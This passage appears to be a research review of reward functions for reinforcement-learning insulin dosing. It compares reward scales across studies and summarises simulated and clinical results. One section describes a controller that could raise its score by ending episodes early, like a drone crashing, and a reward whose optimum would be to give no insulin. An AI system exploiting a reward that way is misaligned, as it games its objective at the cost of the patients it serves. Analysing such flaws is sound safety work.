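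Other rewards depend on which band a glucose reading falls in. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score every reading after a meal, whereas Ahmad and colleagues score only the highest or lowest. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, score hourly readings of hospital patients. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) penalizes the time spent in each band.

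| Reward | Good glucose | High glucose | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | +0.5 | −0.8 above 180, −1 above 300 | −1.5 below 70 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | +50 | +20 just above 180, falling to −20 from 300 | −30 just below 70, falling to −80 below 45 |
| Desman and colleagues | +0.2 from 140 to 180 | −1 from 220 | −1 below 70 |
| *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* | 0 | −1 above 180, −2 above 250 | −3 below 70 |

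Desman and colleagues' score starts to fall as soon as glucose drops below 140, although it seems to treat low and high glucose alike. A reading of 100, though inside the usual range, scores −0.49, the same as a reading of 203. This rewards the policy for staying well above 70. Below 70 the score stops falling, so an hour at 40 brings no larger penalty than an hour at 69, although 40 is far more dangerous.

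Ahmad and colleagues' reward gives −80 for a severe low, −20 for a severe high and 50 for a well-controlled meal. A severe low therefore scores 130 points less than a well-controlled meal, and a severe high scores 70 points less. The first gap is less than twice the second, although the penalty for a severe low is four times that for a severe high. The reward is still cautious, since a dip to 69 lowers the score more than any high does. Ahmad and colleagues gave mild highs positive scores to help avoid lows.

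A reward based on money can produce a very different exchange rate. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a test reward in which one unit of insulin costs about 2.5 times as much as one time step of low glucose. The description includes no cost for high glucose. Under the reward as described, the best policy would be to give no insulin, which would be fatal for a person with type 1 diabetes.

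### More time in range, lower score

Zhu and colleagues illustrate their reward with three insulin doses for the same meal. The counts below of high and low readings are not in the paper, but they reproduce its scores exactly if we assume 60 readings over five hours and no glucose reading above 300.

| Dose | Readings in range | High | Low | Time in range | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
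| 1 | 32 | 28 | 0 | 53.3% | −0.107 |
| 2 | 39 | 21 | 0 | 65.0% | 0.045 |
| 3 | 35 | 19 | 6 | 58.3% | −0.112 |

The third dose keeps glucose in range 15 minutes longer than the first but causes half an hour of low glucose, so it scores lower. If the score counted only time in range, the third dose would rank above the first.

The first dose scores only slightly higher than the third, however. If the penalty for a low reading were 1.4 points instead of 1.5, the third would score higher. A designer who would never accept half an hour of low glucose in exchange for 15 more minutes in range needs a much larger penalty, or a separate limit on time below range.

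### Keeping the patient in the episode

Fox and colleagues' reward is never positive, so a controller could in principle score higher by ending the episode early. In their simulator, an episode ends when glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 1,000, levels that would be life-threatening in a real patient. They warn of this incentive but do not report a controller that exploited it. To discourage early endings, they use a penalty of 100,000 points.

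This penalty is easily large enough that the controller would not gain by ending an episode early, as a drone can by crashing to stop losing points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the controller loses about 56 points per step while a simulated patient is stuck at 400 mg/dL, or a discounted total of 5,600. At the median risk the method achieved, 4.24, the total is only about 420.

When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they removed the penalty and added 100 points to the reward at every step. This bonus keeps the reward positive while blood glucose is between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, and it made returns more consistent during training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty that grows with the time left in the episode, so that ending early is always worse.

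Some designers still use one very large penalty. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a charge of 15,000 points when predicted glucose falls to 39 mg/dL or lower, meant to force cautious dosing. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, consider such a wide range of rewards unhelpful for training. Their reward stays between 0 and 1:

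r = (1 − RI/180)²,

where RI is a glucose risk index that is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL. They halve the reward outside the target range and set it to zero below 50 mg/dL. Because the reward is never negative, ending an episode early gains nothing.

### Results from simulated patients

The table gives the share of time that simulated patients' blood glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the share it was below 70. Comparisons are fair only within a study, because the simulated patients and meal plans differ between studies. Ahmad and Zhao report medians, while the third study, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), reports averages.

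| Study | Controller | In range | Below range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad, 67 adults | Standard dose calculator, announced meals | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| | Learned calculator, announced meals | 75.7% | 0% |
| | Learned calculator, unannounced meals | 71.2% | 0.9% |
| Zhao, 30 patients of all ages | PID controller, informed of carbohydrates | 76.5% | 2.9% |
| | Learned, with two safety measures | 87.5% | 0.8% |
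| Huang, 10 adults | Standard therapy, announced meals | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| | PPO | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| | PPO with safety limiter | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| Huang, 10 children | Standard therapy, announced meals | 66.5% | 8.0% |
| | PPO | 53.2% | 3.5% |
| | PPO with safety limiter | 55.2% | 3.2% |

Ahmad and colleagues' results show that glucose control is worse without meal announcements. Their automatic system relies on a detector that takes 30 to 40 minutes to detect a meal. It detected about 95% of lunches and dinners, 58% of breakfasts and only 8% of snacks. False alarms at dinner led to eight episodes of low glucose. A heavier penalty for low glucose might make the doses smaller, but it would not make the detector faster or more accurate. They also excluded a 68th patient because training failed, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

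Zhao and colleagues call their two safety measures "proactive guidance" and "reactive correction". The guidance is the reward described above. The correction multiplies each dose by

(current glucose / 112.517) × (current glucose / previous glucose)².

For example, the module increases the dose by 39% when glucose rises from 147 to 150 mg/dL and reduces it by 16% when glucose falls from 103 to 100 mg/dL. It also reduces doses at night and stops the pump when glucose is below 80 mg/dL. Because the module can increase doses as well as reduce them, it is not purely a safety filter.

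None of the 30 simulated patients had severely low glucose or a treatment failure during the ten-day tests. Zhao and colleagues compare their controller with published results for another fully automatic one, which had a similar time below range, 0.7%, but only 72.7% in range. Most of the gain over that controller therefore came from less time above range. The team tested ten changes to the learning algorithm on one patient but did not test the reward and the correction module separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

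Huang and colleagues directly compare three rewards. The original subtracts 15 points when glucose is 40 mg/dL or lower, but readings just above 40 still score relatively well. Their version lowers the reward smoothly between 70 and 40, while a simpler alternative halves it throughout that range. In three training runs on one patient, the smooth version learned fastest and most steadily, and the original fluctuated most. But they compare only learning curves and do not report time in range or below range for each reward, so the experiment does not establish that smoothing made treatment safer.

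Their safety limiter simulates 30 possible dose sequences over the next half hour and discards any predicted to cause dangerous glucose levels. The paper gives the lower glucose threshold as 70 in one place and 54 in another. The system then chooses the remaining sequence with the highest reward. If none remains, it adjusts the dose with Zhao and colleagues' formula.

In adults, the limiter raised time in range by 2.5 percentage points but did not reduce time below range. The gain is uncertain because the reported shares for all glucose bands add up to 98% with the limiter and 103% with standard therapy. In children, Huang and colleagues consider the controller worse than standard therapy because time in range was lower. But the controller also cut time below range from 8.0% to 3.2%, while time above 250 mg/dL rose from 4.6% to 15.8%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more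 harmful low glucose is than high glucose.

They also tested their controller on one adult with varying meal sizes, varying mealtimes and random snacks. Time in range stayed above 70% in every case. With random snacks it was 78.8%, compared with 73.3% for PPO alone.

Two of the older studies also found improvements in simulation. Compared with baseline controllers, Fox and colleagues reduced median risk from 8.34 to 4.24 and total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to 6. They found that a reward based on the risk score led to less low glucose than rewards based on time in range or distance from a target. Zhu and colleagues raised average time in range from 74.1% to 80.9% in adults and from 54.9% to 61.6% in adolescents, while reducing low glucose.

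### Evidence from people

Desman and colleagues trained their model, GLUCOSE, on the records of 5,228 people in intensive care after heart surgery and tested it on the records of 920 others and of 649 patients from a second database. No patient received a dose chosen by the model. Its estimated return was higher than that of the treating clinicians, but that estimate was calculated with the model's own reward function.

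In a separate check, two endocrinologists gave the doses they would have chosen for 20 of these patients. They could see how each patient's glucose had developed, while GLUCOSE had data only up to the current hour. For patients from the first database, the model's hourly doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.9 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the doses actually given. For patients from the second, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Two intensive-care specialists, who did not know the source of each dosing plan, rated the model's plans at least as safe as those of senior colleagues.

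These results provide little evidence about meals, because patients eat little or nothing on the first day after heart surgery. Ahmad and colleagues describe two human studies of unannounced meals, both using controllers without reinforcement learning. In one, 29 patients each ate a single unannounced meal, and none had severe low glucose. In the other, 10 patients in hospital and 15 in a supervised hotel used a different controller, and the risk of low glucose was greater than with hybrid systems.

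Most earlier algorithms had been tested only in simulation, though Desman and colleagues cite a 2023 proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning in type 2 diabetes. For GLUCOSE, they propose running the model silently alongside normal care, then conducting a clinical trial.
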